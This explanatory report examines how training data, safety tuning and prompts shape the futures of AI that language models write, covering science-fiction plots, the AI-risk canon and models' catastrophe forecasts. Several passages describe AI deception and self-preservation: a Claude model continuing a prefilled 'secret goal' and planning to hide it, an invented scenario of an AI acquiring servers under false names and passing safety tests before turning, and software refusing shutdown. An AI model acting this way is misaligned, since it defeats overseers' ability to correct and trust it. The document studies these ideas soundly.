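# How Training Data and Safety Tuning Shape the AI Futures That Language Models Write

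## How a language model comes to write about the future of AI

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Some people ask them about the future of AI, whether for a short story about a machine uprising, a briefing on work in 2035 or the odds of human extinction. This report calls any text in which a model depicts the future of AI a portrayal. The books and web pages in the training data, the developer's later tuning and the person asking all influence what a portrayal contains, and these influences are hard to tell apart in the finished text.

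Suppose a user asks a chatbot to "write a scenario for AI in 2040."

### From training text to answer

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The developer takes a huge collection of documents and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that fix its behaviour) so that, given the start of a document, the text that really came next becomes more probable. The unit of prediction is the token, a word or part of a word. The probability of a whole text of n tokens is a product:

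P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each token depends on all the tokens before it, so a page that begins like a consultancy report tends to continue like one.

To predict text well, a model also has to represent the people in it to some degree. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give an example from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They gave a model that had only been through pretraining the opening of a story about Linda, who wants her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job. In the finished passage, David wants the job himself and writes a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story plausibly, a model has to keep track of what each character wants and knows. Marks and colleagues use the term "personas" for the characters a model can simulate, including real people, fictional characters, and real and fictional AI systems.

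For the 2040 request, the model can draw on text it saw in pretraining, such as novels set in the 2040s, forecasts, company reports and forum arguments about whether anyone will survive the decade. After pretraining, it is a base model, which continues documents and has not yet been trained to answer requests. Given only the user's sentence, it might continue with "Use at least 500 words and cite two sources", as if the sentence came from a homework sheet.

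Many developers add midtraining, a shorter stage at the end of pretraining that uses selected, higher-quality text. They can use it to change the mix of text on a chosen subject. Marks and colleagues report that Anthropic has used such a stage to train on invented stories of AIs behaving admirably, because many fictional AIs, such as the Terminator and HAL 9000, are bad role models. A model trained on many stories of admirable AIs might portray AI differently when it writes about 2040.

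Post-training then turns the base model into a chat model, which follows instructions and converses. The developer formats the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", and the model predicts the Assistant's next turn. A base model can do a rough version of this without post-training. In 2021, researchers got helpful replies from one by placing fourteen sample conversations before the user's question. Post-training changes the model's parameters so that the Assistant's replies come closer to what the developer wants. The resulting character, usually a helpful AI, is called the assistant persona.

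This stage includes several kinds of training, which affect the 2040 scenario in different ways. Instruction training is why the model responds to the request by writing a scenario. Preference tuning makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers that people or other models rated highly. If raters like tidy headings and a constructive last paragraph, the scenario may have both, regardless of what was in the training text about 2040. Safety training teaches the model to decline or limit some requests. It would seldom affect a request this mild, but it could matter a good deal if the user wanted the scenario to include the working details of an engineered pandemic.

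Some companies publish a developer specification, a document that sets out how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's specification as of March 2026. Instructions can come from OpenAI, the developer of an application or the user, and when they conflict the model should follow the higher authority. A small set of hard rules applies to everyone. The rest are defaults, the company's best guess at what the model should do when nobody has stated a preference. Context alone can change a default about tone or style, but only an explicit instruction can override one about truthfulness or objectivity. The 2040 request doesn't specify a length, mood or audience, or whether AI turns out well, so it leaves much of the response to defaults.

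However, the document is a poor guide to what a given model will write. OpenAI describes it as partly a target, usually up to three months ahead of how its models currently behave, and lists ways in which models miss it. Training can lag behind the text, accidentally teach the opposite of what it says, or teach a model to give the right answers for the wrong reasons, so that it fails in unfamiliar situations.

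After training, the text supplied with each request also shapes what the model writes. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the company or an application's developer places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. A game studio might use one to request menace, and a bank might request sober prose. Stored memories of earlier chats and the user's standing instructions can be added in the same way. The wording of the request matters too. The word "scenario" makes the response more likely to resemble a planning document, while "story" makes fiction more likely, and "Write a scenario for how AI goes wrong by 2040" already specifies a bad ending.

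The last influence is chance. At each step the model gives every possible next token a score z, and the program converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. A common rule is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T),

where T, the temperature, sets how adventurous the draw is. A low T concentrates probability on the top candidates; a high T spreads it out. Small differences compound, because each token conditions the ones that follow. If an early sentence happens to mention a treaty, diplomacy may run through the whole scenario, and if it mentions a blackout the same model may write a disaster. A single answer is thus one draw from a wide distribution, and a claim about how a model portrays 2040 needs many draws behind it.

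### Words in character

Throughout this process, the model predicts what a certain kind of document would contain, or what a certain character would say, about 2040, and no one asks what the model itself believes. For this reason, Marks and colleagues distinguish the language model from the Assistant, comparing them to an author and a character in the author's story.

In their most telling example, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants and wrote the start of its private reasoning for it, a sentence about taking care not to reveal "my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips" and went on to plan how to keep the goal hidden. An AI that turns the world into paperclips is a common example in writing about AI takeover. The researchers find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training rewarded this particular goal. More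 likely, they think, the opening implied an AI with a secret goal, and the model supplied the best-known one.

This is one completion, from an opening that strongly suggested a villain, so it shows only that such borrowing can happen. The theory behind it also has acknowledged limits. It is unclear how completely personas explain what chat models do, and the underlying model might have aims of its own apart from any character. These limits justify only a modest conclusion, that a portrayal does not necessarily state a belief and that readers need evidence from outside the text to tell whether it does.

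### Story, scenario, forecast, self-description

Some kinds of portrayal commit their writer to more than others. The openings in the table are invented examples that show how much one model's answers could differ.

| Kind of portrayal | Invented opening |
|---|---|
| Story | "The harbour cranes stopped at ten past four, all of them, and Ines knew they had not broken down." |
| Scenario | "By 2040 most large economies license advanced AI much as they license power stations. The practice dates from the grid failures of 2033." |
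| Probability forecast | "I would put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills a billion people by 2040 at roughly 4%." |
| Description of the model's own future | "Newer models will have replaced me long before 2040, and I see nothing in that to fear." |

The four entries in the table don't contradict one another. A story needs trouble, and a writer who thinks disaster is unlikely can still write a good story about one. The forecast is the only entry that puts a number on an event, so it is the only one anyone can score once 2040 arrives. In the self-description, the assistant persona talks about itself, and the developer may have directly shaped what it says. Marks and colleagues note that comfort with being switched off is rare among fictional characters, and suggest deliberately writing it into training data.

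A scenario is harder to define, but the term has a fairly strict meaning in foresight work, where organisations prepare for several possible futures at once. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) collects the usual tests. A scenario must be plausible, meaning that it could happen, even if it is unlikely. It must also be consistent with itself, bear on the decision at hand, and challenge what the organisation already expects. A further test applies to the whole set, whose members should differ in structure and not merely vary one base case. The 2040 request is for one scenario, so the response cannot meet that last test, and the future the model produces most readily appears without alternatives.

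Some published scenarios also depart from the planners' meaning of the word. In *AI 2040*, a long scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction". If a model answered the 2040 request with a warning, a proposal or a best guess, its answer would have a precedent.

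### Who reads such texts

Foresight professionals already draft with language models. The World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025), written with the OECD, reports a survey of 167 practitioners in 55 countries. Two-thirds used AI in their work, and 63% of those used it to develop scenarios. About half of respondents relied on off-the-shelf tools, most commonly Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, so the defaults of a few companies' chat models affect many planning documents. The survey drew on three professional networks and covered scenarios on every subject, so it is weak evidence about the general public or about AI futures in particular.

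Practitioners also know the drafts are rough. The OECD's *Instant scenarios*, a guide to writing them with generative AI, calls the method "fast-food foresight" and says unreviewed results are good enough only for informal internal discussion. Abdelwahed and colleagues, summarising earlier research, report that model-written narratives read smoothly but are often inconsistent. The smoothness may be the larger worry, because a hurried reader will notice it rather than the inconsistencies.

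Written scenarios about AI have recently reached some powerful readers. People wrote the three best-known ones, so they are evidence of the form's reach but not of what models produce. The first was *AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, which ends in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Rodriguez and Cox put its readership in the millions. In an interview quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, Vice President JD Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on". The same response argues that much of the audience took the scenario as a warning about competition with China and missed its warning about unsafe AI. If so, even a very detailed scenario does not ensure that readers draw the intended lesson.

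In February 2026 the investment research firm Citrini Research published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", written as a market memo from June 2028. In the memo, AI agents have replaced white-collar workers, consumer spending has collapsed, the S&P 500 has fallen 38% and unemployment stands at 10.2% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*). The memo appeared on a Sunday, and the next day IBM's shares fell 13% and those of the software firms Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler each fell more than 9% (Small, 2026, *The Dow Dropped 800 Points*). Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

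The memo was only part of the reason stocks fell. City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off* notes that trade uncertainty and a new tool from Anthropic were also unsettling investors. Many of the stocks that fell hard were ones the memo had named, which suggests it had some effect, although they were also the obvious ones to sell for anyone already nervous about AI. In a formal rebuttal from the trading firm Citadel Securities, its strategist Frank Flight answered that job postings for software engineers were up 11% on the year, and that a technology's ability to improve itself does not make it spread through an economy at the same speed. Citrini had labelled the piece a scenario and not a prediction, but that did little to calm anyone. The economist Paul Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, compared the episode to the panic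 over Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which had also carried disclaimers.

In June 2026, *Europe 2031* (Juijn, Petropoulos and colleagues, 2026) told the story of a European Commission official who fails to get Europe to act in time. It ends with the EU surrendering control of ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, to the United States. *Europe 2031* credits *AI 2027* with the format and says it uses fiction to make the stakes felt "in your bones". *Europe’s doomsday AI scenario comes alive* (Schaefer, 2026) reported that it was widely discussed in Brussels technology circles, where critics objected that it neglected AI safety and caricatured officials. Members of the European Parliament read it, and it informed unofficial talks between British and German diplomats, according to a Guardian report cited in *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction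 Has Gone Dangerously Viral* (Pearl, 2026).

Pearl published a book of hypothetical disasters, told readers not to act on them, and still gets requests for advice. This is only one author's experience, but the Citrini episode is consistent with it. A chat model can attach the same disclaimer to every scenario it writes, but there is no obvious reason to expect it to work better than Pearl's did.

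### Direct and indirect evidence

Few researchers have directly studied what language models write about the future of AI. A direct study might collect a thousand model-written scenarios for 2040 and count how many include a catastrophe. Indirect studies examine models' fiction on any subject, their advice, or their general behaviour. If models give most of their stories a happy ending, their AI stories probably end happily too, but this inference could be wrong. A model's portrayals of AI may be blander than the rest of its fiction if its developer trained it with special care on questions about AI. They may also be darker, because the training text contains so many stories about rebellious machines.

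## Science-fiction plots in training text and in models' stories

Stories about intelligent machines predate language models by more than two thousand years, and a few plots recur in these stories.

### The stock of plots

The best-known plot is the rebellion. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", manufactured workers rise up and destroy humanity. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, kills astronauts to protect a secret mission, and Skynet, the defence network in *The Terminator*, starts a nuclear war.

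Helpful machines are much older. *The automaton chronicles* (Cave and Dihal, 2018) traces them back to the *Iliad*, in which the god Hephaestus makes golden handmaidens to help at his forge. In some modern stories, the helper is a guardian that runs a whole society for people's good, like the Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. Other machines want to be human, like the robot in *Bicentennial Man*.

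The lone inventor and the seductive android often appear in the same plot, which goes back to Ovid's tale of Pygmalion, a sculptor who falls in love with his own statue. *Experimental Narratives* (Beguš, 2023) describes the creator in this tradition as usually isolated and eccentric, and the creation as a beautiful woman who has no voice in the earlier versions.

The standard classification comes from *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), for which Cave and Dihal surveyed 300 works of fiction and nonfiction. They found four hopes, each connected to a matching fear by the question of control. For example, the hope that machines will do all the work becomes a fear once people are no longer in charge. In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal then presented one-sentence versions of all eight hopes and fears to a sample of 1,078 people in the UK.

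| Hope | Matching fear | Had heard of it (hope / fear) | Felt concerned (hope / fear) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity | 19% / 13% | 21% / 38% |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant | 53% / 55% | 13% / 51% |
| Gratification: machines that fulfil desires | Alienation: people becoming redundant to each other | 16% / 20% | 30% / 51% |
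| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turning against us | 30% / 44% | 34% / 45% |

The wording for obsolescence and alienation overlapped by mistake, so the difference between their results is unreliable. Each fear still worried more people than its paired hope did. The scheme sorts stories by what humans want from machines, which may be why stories about machines that want to be human don't clearly fit.

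Fictional machines also usually behave badly. In *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) had a language model list decisions that AIs and robots face in 824 works, and asked people which actions they would accept. People accepted the fictional machine's own choice in 21.2% of cases. That figure comes from only 51 test questions, and the model worked from memory and got some plots wrong. For example, it wrote that Skynet attacks to save the planet in *The Terminator*, but in the film Skynet is protecting itself.

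These plots have little to do with how a language model works, as Underwood (2021) argued in *Science fiction hasn't prepared us to imagine machine learning* when GPT-3 was new. HAL and the Terminator have goals and make plans, whereas GPT-3 had learned patterns of association between symbols and produced sentences by estimating what text was probable, with no intention behind them. Underwood prefers a comparison to Jorge Luis Borges's "The Library of Babel", a story about an endless library of unread books. On this view, a language model is like a door to any shelf in that library, and stories about robot servants and enemies prepare readers for the wrong thing.

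Daily Friend's *Sci-fi grokked AI when your grandpa was still young* (2026) defends the genre on the grounds that novelists and film-makers were arguing about machine consciousness and machines taking people's jobs long before ChatGPT. The column and Underwood can both be right, since the column is about the questions AI raises and Underwood is mostly concerned with how it works. The contrast Underwood draws has also weakened. Underwood's essay treats autonomous AI as perhaps a few decades away, but developers already run language models as agents that pursue goals through long tasks, and HAL resembles such an agent more than it resembled GPT-3. However, the older stories contain almost nothing about training data, system prompts or thousands of copies of one model running at once, so a model that continues in their style will probably leave those things out too.

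### Fiction in the training text

Most developers don't publish their training data, so estimates of how much fiction it contains come from a few open or leaked collections. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (Roland and So, 2026) cites an investigation for *The Atlantic* in which Alex Reisner found that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA were fiction.

Books are only part of a corpus, however. The data that the Allen Institute for AI publishes for its OLMo 3 model includes about 3.89 billion pretraining documents. Hamilton and Mimno (2026) report in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* that 33 million of these, under 1%, are labeled "Literature". Literature's share of the words may well be higher, because a novel and a forum post each count as one document.

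Storytelling also turns up outside fiction, in memoirs, news and forum posts. In *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026) scored about 13 million passages from Dolma, an open corpus of three trillion tokens, for features such as conflict, characters' thoughts and sensory detail. Narrative was spread very unevenly across sources, topics and formats, so a developer who adds or drops a whole source changes the amount of storytelling without measuring it. None of this work separates stories about AI from other stories, so it is unknown how much pretraining text describes a machine rebelling.

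There is better evidence that models know the famous examples. Chang, Cramer and colleagues (2023) report in *Speak, Memory* that the books GPT-4 had memorised most strongly included science fiction and fantasy, bestsellers, and popular works out of copyright. Their test hides a character's name in a short passage and asks the model to supply it. Beguš applied the test to works about artificial humans, and the GPT models recognised every film and television script tried, including *Her*, *Ex Machina*, *Blade Runner* and *The Terminator*.

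To find out what novels contribute to training, Roland and So trained two versions of BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in missing words. They trained one on two billion words of Wikipedia and the other on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia plus 500 million words of novels. On novels in neither training set, the Wikipedia version correctly predicted 54% of hidden words and the mixed version 66%. The researchers reported a gain of 1.03 bits per word, so the mixed version gave the correct word about twice the probability, as a geometric average (2^1.03 ≈ 2.04).

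The mixed version was better at predicting words such as "you", "she", "know", "want" and "could", even in Wikipedia articles. When generating sentences, the Wikipedia version produced election dates and chart positions. About half of the mixed version's sentences contained dialogue, and another quarter narrated what a character thought or did. BERT is small and old, and the experiment did not involve AI stories, but it suggests that novels teach a model to write about characters who know and want things, as the machine must in most AI plots.

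### How a prompt selects a genre

Nobody programs a list of genres into a model, but Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how strongly a prompt's wording favours one of them:

P(genre | prompt) ∝ P(prompt | genre) × P(genre).

The opening "The AI woke up" contains no threat, but it can make a machine rebellion more likely to follow, as an example with invented numbers shows. If one document in 100 is science fiction, and this sentence is 200 times as common there as elsewhere, the sentence raises the odds that a document is science fiction from 1:99 to 200:99, a probability of about 67%. If a machine rebels in 30% of science-fiction documents and 1% of the others, the chance of a rebellion rises from about 1.3% before the prompt to about 20% after it.

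Two very different documents can also begin with the same event. For example, the software that controls an electricity grid might keep running after engineers try to turn it off. A user might begin a story with "The AI woke up at 3.14 a.m. When the engineers ordered it to shut down, it refused." A memo might begin with "To: Minister for Energy. Subject: grid-control software did not complete shutdown, 12 May, 03:14."

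In the story, "woke up" and "refused" imply that the software has a mind and a will, so the continuation has to include a motive. One of the engineers will probably get a name and a private doubt. The lights may go out across the city, and the machine may explain itself in a calm voice. The memo is more likely to continue with a timeline, the number of households affected, a suspected fault in the access permissions and a recommendation for an independent review. It has no place for a motive, even if the software had one, so it is unlikely to include the possibility that the system was resisting. A minister might need to know about that possibility, and also about the permissions, which the story is unlikely to mention.

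People also do this to real events. The historian Yuval Noah Harari said on television and in the *New York Times* that GPT-4 could not solve a captcha, a visual puzzle that keeps bots off websites, so it hired a human worker online and claimed to have impaired vision. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), Amanda Gefter checks his account against the transcripts of the experiment and calls it "wildly misleading". A retelling like Harari's can become training text for later models.

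The best measurement of genre selection in AI-themed stories comes from Beguš, who used a two-sentence prompt in which a human creates an artificial human and either the creator or another human falls in love with it. Beguš gave the two versions to 250 crowdworkers in 2019, before they could have used a chatbot to write their stories, and collected 80 continuations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March 2023. All the human and model stories involved science or technology, even though the prompt didn't mention a laboratory and Pygmalion was an artist in the original myth.

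More careful prompting can get a model to write a less stock story. Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* describes an experiment by Catherine Clarke and Murray Shanahan, who gave a chatbot the start of a story and asked it to write the rest. The chatbot wrote flat stories from crude prompts and more literary prose from more refined ones.

### What models write about AI

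The GPT stories in Beguš's experiment were much alike. They tended to begin "Once upon a time" in a gleaming city of the future, where a brilliant scientist builds a humanoid that nobody can tell from a person. They usually closed with a moral, such as "love knows no boundaries". Beguš calls them "overwhelmingly techno-positive", and the romance in them rarely fails. Some themes appeared only in the crowdworkers' stories, including loneliness (25 stories), grief (11) and violence by or against the artificial humans.

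The models' stories also had more female creators (25%, compared with 10% in the crowdworkers' stories). A quarter of GPT-4's stories had a same-sex couple, compared with 7.3% of the human ones. The models' descriptions of artificial humans were more traditional. They described male and female ones as extraordinarily intelligent equally often, 21 times each, but called the female ones beautiful 19 times and the male ones three times.

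So the models' stories kept the lone inventor and the attractive android but dropped the violence that usually goes with them in fiction. The prompt was about love, which partly explains this, and a prompt about a missile system might have produced something quite different. The models also date from 2023 and are long out of date. Nobody appears to have published a comparable count for current models, or counted how often their AI stories contain a rebellion, a guardian or an awakening. Such a count would not be hard to do. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) extracted 88,919 characters from 44,782 stories by 20 models, though the stories were not about AI.

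In spring 2025, soon after OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new image generator, users began asking it for comics about its own life. Many of the comics they posted were bleak, showing a robot constrained by rules or losing its memory at the end of each chat. These examples show that a chat model can produce such comics, but not how often it does, because people are more likely to post an unsettling comic than a dull one and rarely include the whole conversation or their saved instructions. The request itself also encourages bleak themes, since a comic about a robot's inner life needs the robot to have a problem, and science fiction has made captivity, erasure and the longing to be human the obvious choices.

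Models can be more guarded when they write about themselves. *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026) is a collection of animal fables that models wrote about AIs and people, some of them in the persona of Sydney, Microsoft's erratic 2023 chatbot. All the models wrote shorter texts when the subject was their own situation. The collection attributes this to developers training models to describe themselves in human terms but to avoid talking about their problems or negative feelings.

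The fables also have recurring images. When an octopus appears, it tends to stand for the AI, and it is sometimes called Loom. The collection connects the octopus with the idea, from recent writing about language models, that a model is a simulator of many characters, which is not one of the old film plots.

### The gap in human imagination

People have a similar stock of plots to draw on. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 university students in Budapest, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25, after ChatGPT had appeared. None studied science or engineering. The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and separately asked what the student expected to happen.

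The students easily imagined bad futures, complete with plots. Some gave only a title ("Like the Matrix!") and assumed the interviewer would know the story. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Fifty of the 60 brought up science fiction unprompted, although 45 said they didn't like the genre.

The good futures, such as better healthcare or robots that wash the dishes, were shorter and vaguer. Vicsek and Pinter call this the "AI futures imagination gap", meaning that people can imagine and elaborate bad futures better than good ones. They attribute it to the many dystopian templates in circulation and the lack of utopian ones.

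The gap is in what the students imagined rather than what they believed. Most thought the disaster plots were exaggerated and put them 100 or 200 years away, but considered modest improvements in comfort achievable. Students in the later group relied less on films because they had used AI themselves. The sample is a small group of young, educated people in one city, so it does not show how common the gap is elsewhere.

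Unlike the students, Beguš's models wrote happy stories almost every time, but the happy outcomes were vague. "Love knows no boundaries" is no more detailed than a student's hope that healthcare and education "would be much better", and neither describes how people would live. If models learned from the same films and books as the students, they may also have more material for a detailed disaster than for a detailed success, even if they default to happy stories. Beguš and the Budapest interviewers set different tasks, so their results can't settle this. Researchers could test it by asking a model for one good and one bad version of 2040 and counting the named institutions, decisions and turning points in each.

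Some organisations are trying to supply the missing hopeful stories about AI. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told Scientific American that every early article about its AI work "had a Terminator in it". The institute now runs competitions for hopeful fiction, and one entry imagines a central AI that distributes goods fairly. Training experiments can test whether such stories change a model's behaviour.

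### Is the model only reflecting its culture?

People often defend a gloomy or clichéd AI story by saying that the model is only reflecting the culture it learned from. There is some support for this. Beguš found that, in stories by both people and models, the artificial human was less often female when the creator and the lover were separate characters, and the effect was similar in size for both groups. The models had evidently learned a fairly subtle pattern in how people tell the story.

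But Hamilton and Mimno found that models' stories do not even roughly match the proportions of their training text. They collected 20,000 stories from four models, using prompts as simple as "Write a story." At least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "Elara", "clockmaker" and "lighthouse", appeared in 88.3% of the stories. Over half of the stories had a lighthouse. "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels, and it was also rare in OLMo 3's pretraining text.

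The words were somewhat more common in the stories used for post-training, but only 3,053 of those 78,958 stories contained any of them. The share rose from 3.0% in the example answers used for instruction training to 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the data for the last stage, reinforcement learning. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that tuning steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, so that they default to a few harmless stories, but they have not tested this. If they are right, tuning could also make models less likely to write about copyrighted AI characters such as HAL and Skynet than about generic characters such as an unnamed brilliant scientist.

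The models' stories also don't reflect what users ask for. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) studied more than 500,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations and found fiction in over a third of them, much of it fan fiction and erotica. About three-quarters of the stories in OLMo 3's post-training data derive from the same collection. OLMo 3 writes about lighthouse keepers even though they rarely appear in those stories.

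These counts cover stories in general, so applying them to AI futures is an inference. Sermanet and colleagues ran a more direct test, though of choices rather than stories. When they put a language model in the position of HAL, Skynet and other fictional machines, people accepted its choices 79.4% of the time, against 21.2% for the fictional machines' own choices. With a prompt designed to make the model misbehave, its figure fell to 23.3%. The training text was the same with and without that prompt, so it cannot explain the drop.

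## AI-risk writing and published forecasts as sources for model scenarios

Models can also learn from non-fiction how an AI future is supposed to unfold. For about 25 years, philosophers, computer scientists and forecasters have written about how advanced AI could end badly, and much of their work is free online. Their books, essays, forum posts and scenarios form an AI-risk canon with its own recurring plots.

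*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares the AI-risk canon with two rivals. Accelerationist writing predicts that AI will bring abundance if governments leave it alone, while critical scholarship concentrates on present harms such as surveillance and bias. A model asked for a scenario about jobs could draw on any of the three, but a model asked about catastrophe is more likely to draw on the canon, because the other two discuss extinction much less.

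### Where the ideas come from

The oldest idea is recursive self-improvement. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine that is good at designing machines builds a better one, which builds a better one still. Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) added that the last stage, from roughly human ability to far beyond it, might take days rather than years.

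The same essay describes the paperclip maximiser, a superintelligence whose top goal is to manufacture paperclips because its well-meaning programmers made a mistake. It turns the earth, and then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories. Bostrom argued that a machine need not have human motives. It might serve people with no wish to revolt, or it might pursue an arbitrary goal and resist any attempt to change it. The paperclip maximiser differs from the robots in older fiction such as *R.U.R.*, who rise up against their masters, because it does harm without any hostility towards people.

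The theory of instrumental goals explains why such a machine would resist. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, defend themselves and acquire resources, unless their designers counteract these tendencies. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which states that some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. An agent can do more for its goal if it keeps existing, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off even if it doesn't value its own survival. It also has a reason to keep its goal, because a future self with a different goal would stop working on the present one. Bostrom allowed exceptions, such as an agent that might change its own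 goals so that others could trust its promises.

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom named the treacherous turn, in which a weak AI with bad goals behaves well because people would otherwise correct it, then stops once they no longer can. Good behaviour in tests is therefore poor evidence of good goals. The race between laboratories explains why nobody waits for better evidence. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple mathematical model in which each team can work faster by taking fewer precautions, so a team that would rather be careful may skip some for fear of coming second.

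### The dated scenario

*AI 2027* sets out most of these ideas in a dated timeline, with headings such as "Mid 2025: Stumbling Agents" and "February 2027: China Steals Agent-2". OpenBrain, a fictional American company, uses each of its models to speed up research on the next. Agent-1 makes its algorithmic progress 50% faster. By March 2027 the company is running 200,000 copies of Agent-3, and progress is four times as fast. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, stays close enough behind that OpenBrain never feels able to slow down. In April the safety team finds Agent-3's behaviour equally consistent with two explanations, that it has absorbed the company's rules or that it is plotting and "just biding its time".

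The scenario was written one period at a time until it reached an ending, then discarded and written again the same way. A second, more hopeful ending, added later, branches off from roughly the same premises. The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

Co-author Eli Lifland described the tradeoff of including so much detail in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview. Vague statements are more likely to come true, but specific ones give people a hypothesis to examine. If a scenario has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of happening given the ones before it, the whole scenario has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. *AI 2027* warns readers that its account becomes much less grounded after 2026. In November 2025, its authors added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year for artificial general intelligence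 (AGI), AI that matches people at most mental work, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

A model can reproduce the monthly headings of *AI 2027* in seconds, without the scenario's exercises, comments or later corrections. Researchers have also drawn test questions from *AI 2027* for experiments that train models on text about AI.

### Spotting the canon in a generated scenario

The invented specimen below has one line for nearly every element.

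| Line | What it borrows |
|---|---|
| "March 2031: Meridian-4 Comes Online" | The dated heading and numbered model of *AI 2027*. |
| "Meridian-3 wrote most of its training code, and Meridian-4 is already designing its successor." | Recursive self-improvement. The pace now depends on the machines. |
| "Helix Labs built it to cut the cost of delivering parcels." | The paperclip maximiser: a dull goal, with no limit and no malice. |
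| "By May it has rented servers in eleven countries under other names." | Instrumental goals. Extra computing power and spare copies would help with parcels or with anything else. |
| "The safety team asks for six weeks. The board allows four days, because a laboratory in Shenzhen is close behind." | The race between laboratories. |
| "Meridian-4 passes every safety test." | The set-up for a treacherous turn. A safe system would pass, and so would a patient unsafe one. |
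| "On 9 November the parcels stop." | The turn itself. A film villain would probably have made a speech. |

A match with AI-risk writing does not prove that the model drew on it, because newspapers also cover races between AI companies, and HAL 9000 resisted being switched off decades before Omohundro explained why a machine might. The machine's motive is a better clue to the source, since resentment suggests fiction and indifference suggests Bostrom. Vocabulary is a still better clue, because terms such as "instrumental convergence" and "deceptive alignment" (pretending to share people's goals during training) rarely occur outside AI-safety writing.

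No published study appears to have counted how often these elements occur in model-written scenarios. The closest evidence comes from models' forecasts, which contain descriptions of what could go wrong and estimates of how likely it is.

### The probability of catastrophe

"P(doom)" is a person's subjective probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard way to calculate it. Each estimate depends on the person's judgement about how soon advanced AI will arrive, how hard it will be to control and how well governments will respond.

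*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) was the first large study of the probabilities that models give for this risk. On 6 November 2026, Kauk asked models from 33 developers for the probability of AI advances "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", a question taken word for word from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Each model answered five times at every reasoning setting it offered, with no web access and no system prompt. Kauk analysed the answers of 241 models.

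| | 241 models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation (percentage points) | 4.6 | 23.0 |

The models' answers hardly differ on questions that widely divide the researchers. Kauk averaged each model's five answers, which narrows the models' spread a little, but not nearly enough to explain the fivefold difference.

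The most likely reason is that the models learned from the same published estimates. In 18% of their explanations they referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and Kauk notes that more responses may have done so in reasoning that the study did not analyse. The question and its results may also have been in the training data. The models may have chosen 10% because they saw that figure in summaries of the survey more often than the researchers' median of 5%. For example, *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. This explanation for the 10% figure is a guess that nobody has tested.

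Kauk also asked models to choose the most likely cause of such a disaster from four options. They chose loss of control over AI in 88% of answers, competitive pressure (the AI race) in 10%, accidents within organisations in 1%, and malicious use almost never. The most common answer matches the usual story in AI-risk writing, although a question about extinction favours that answer.

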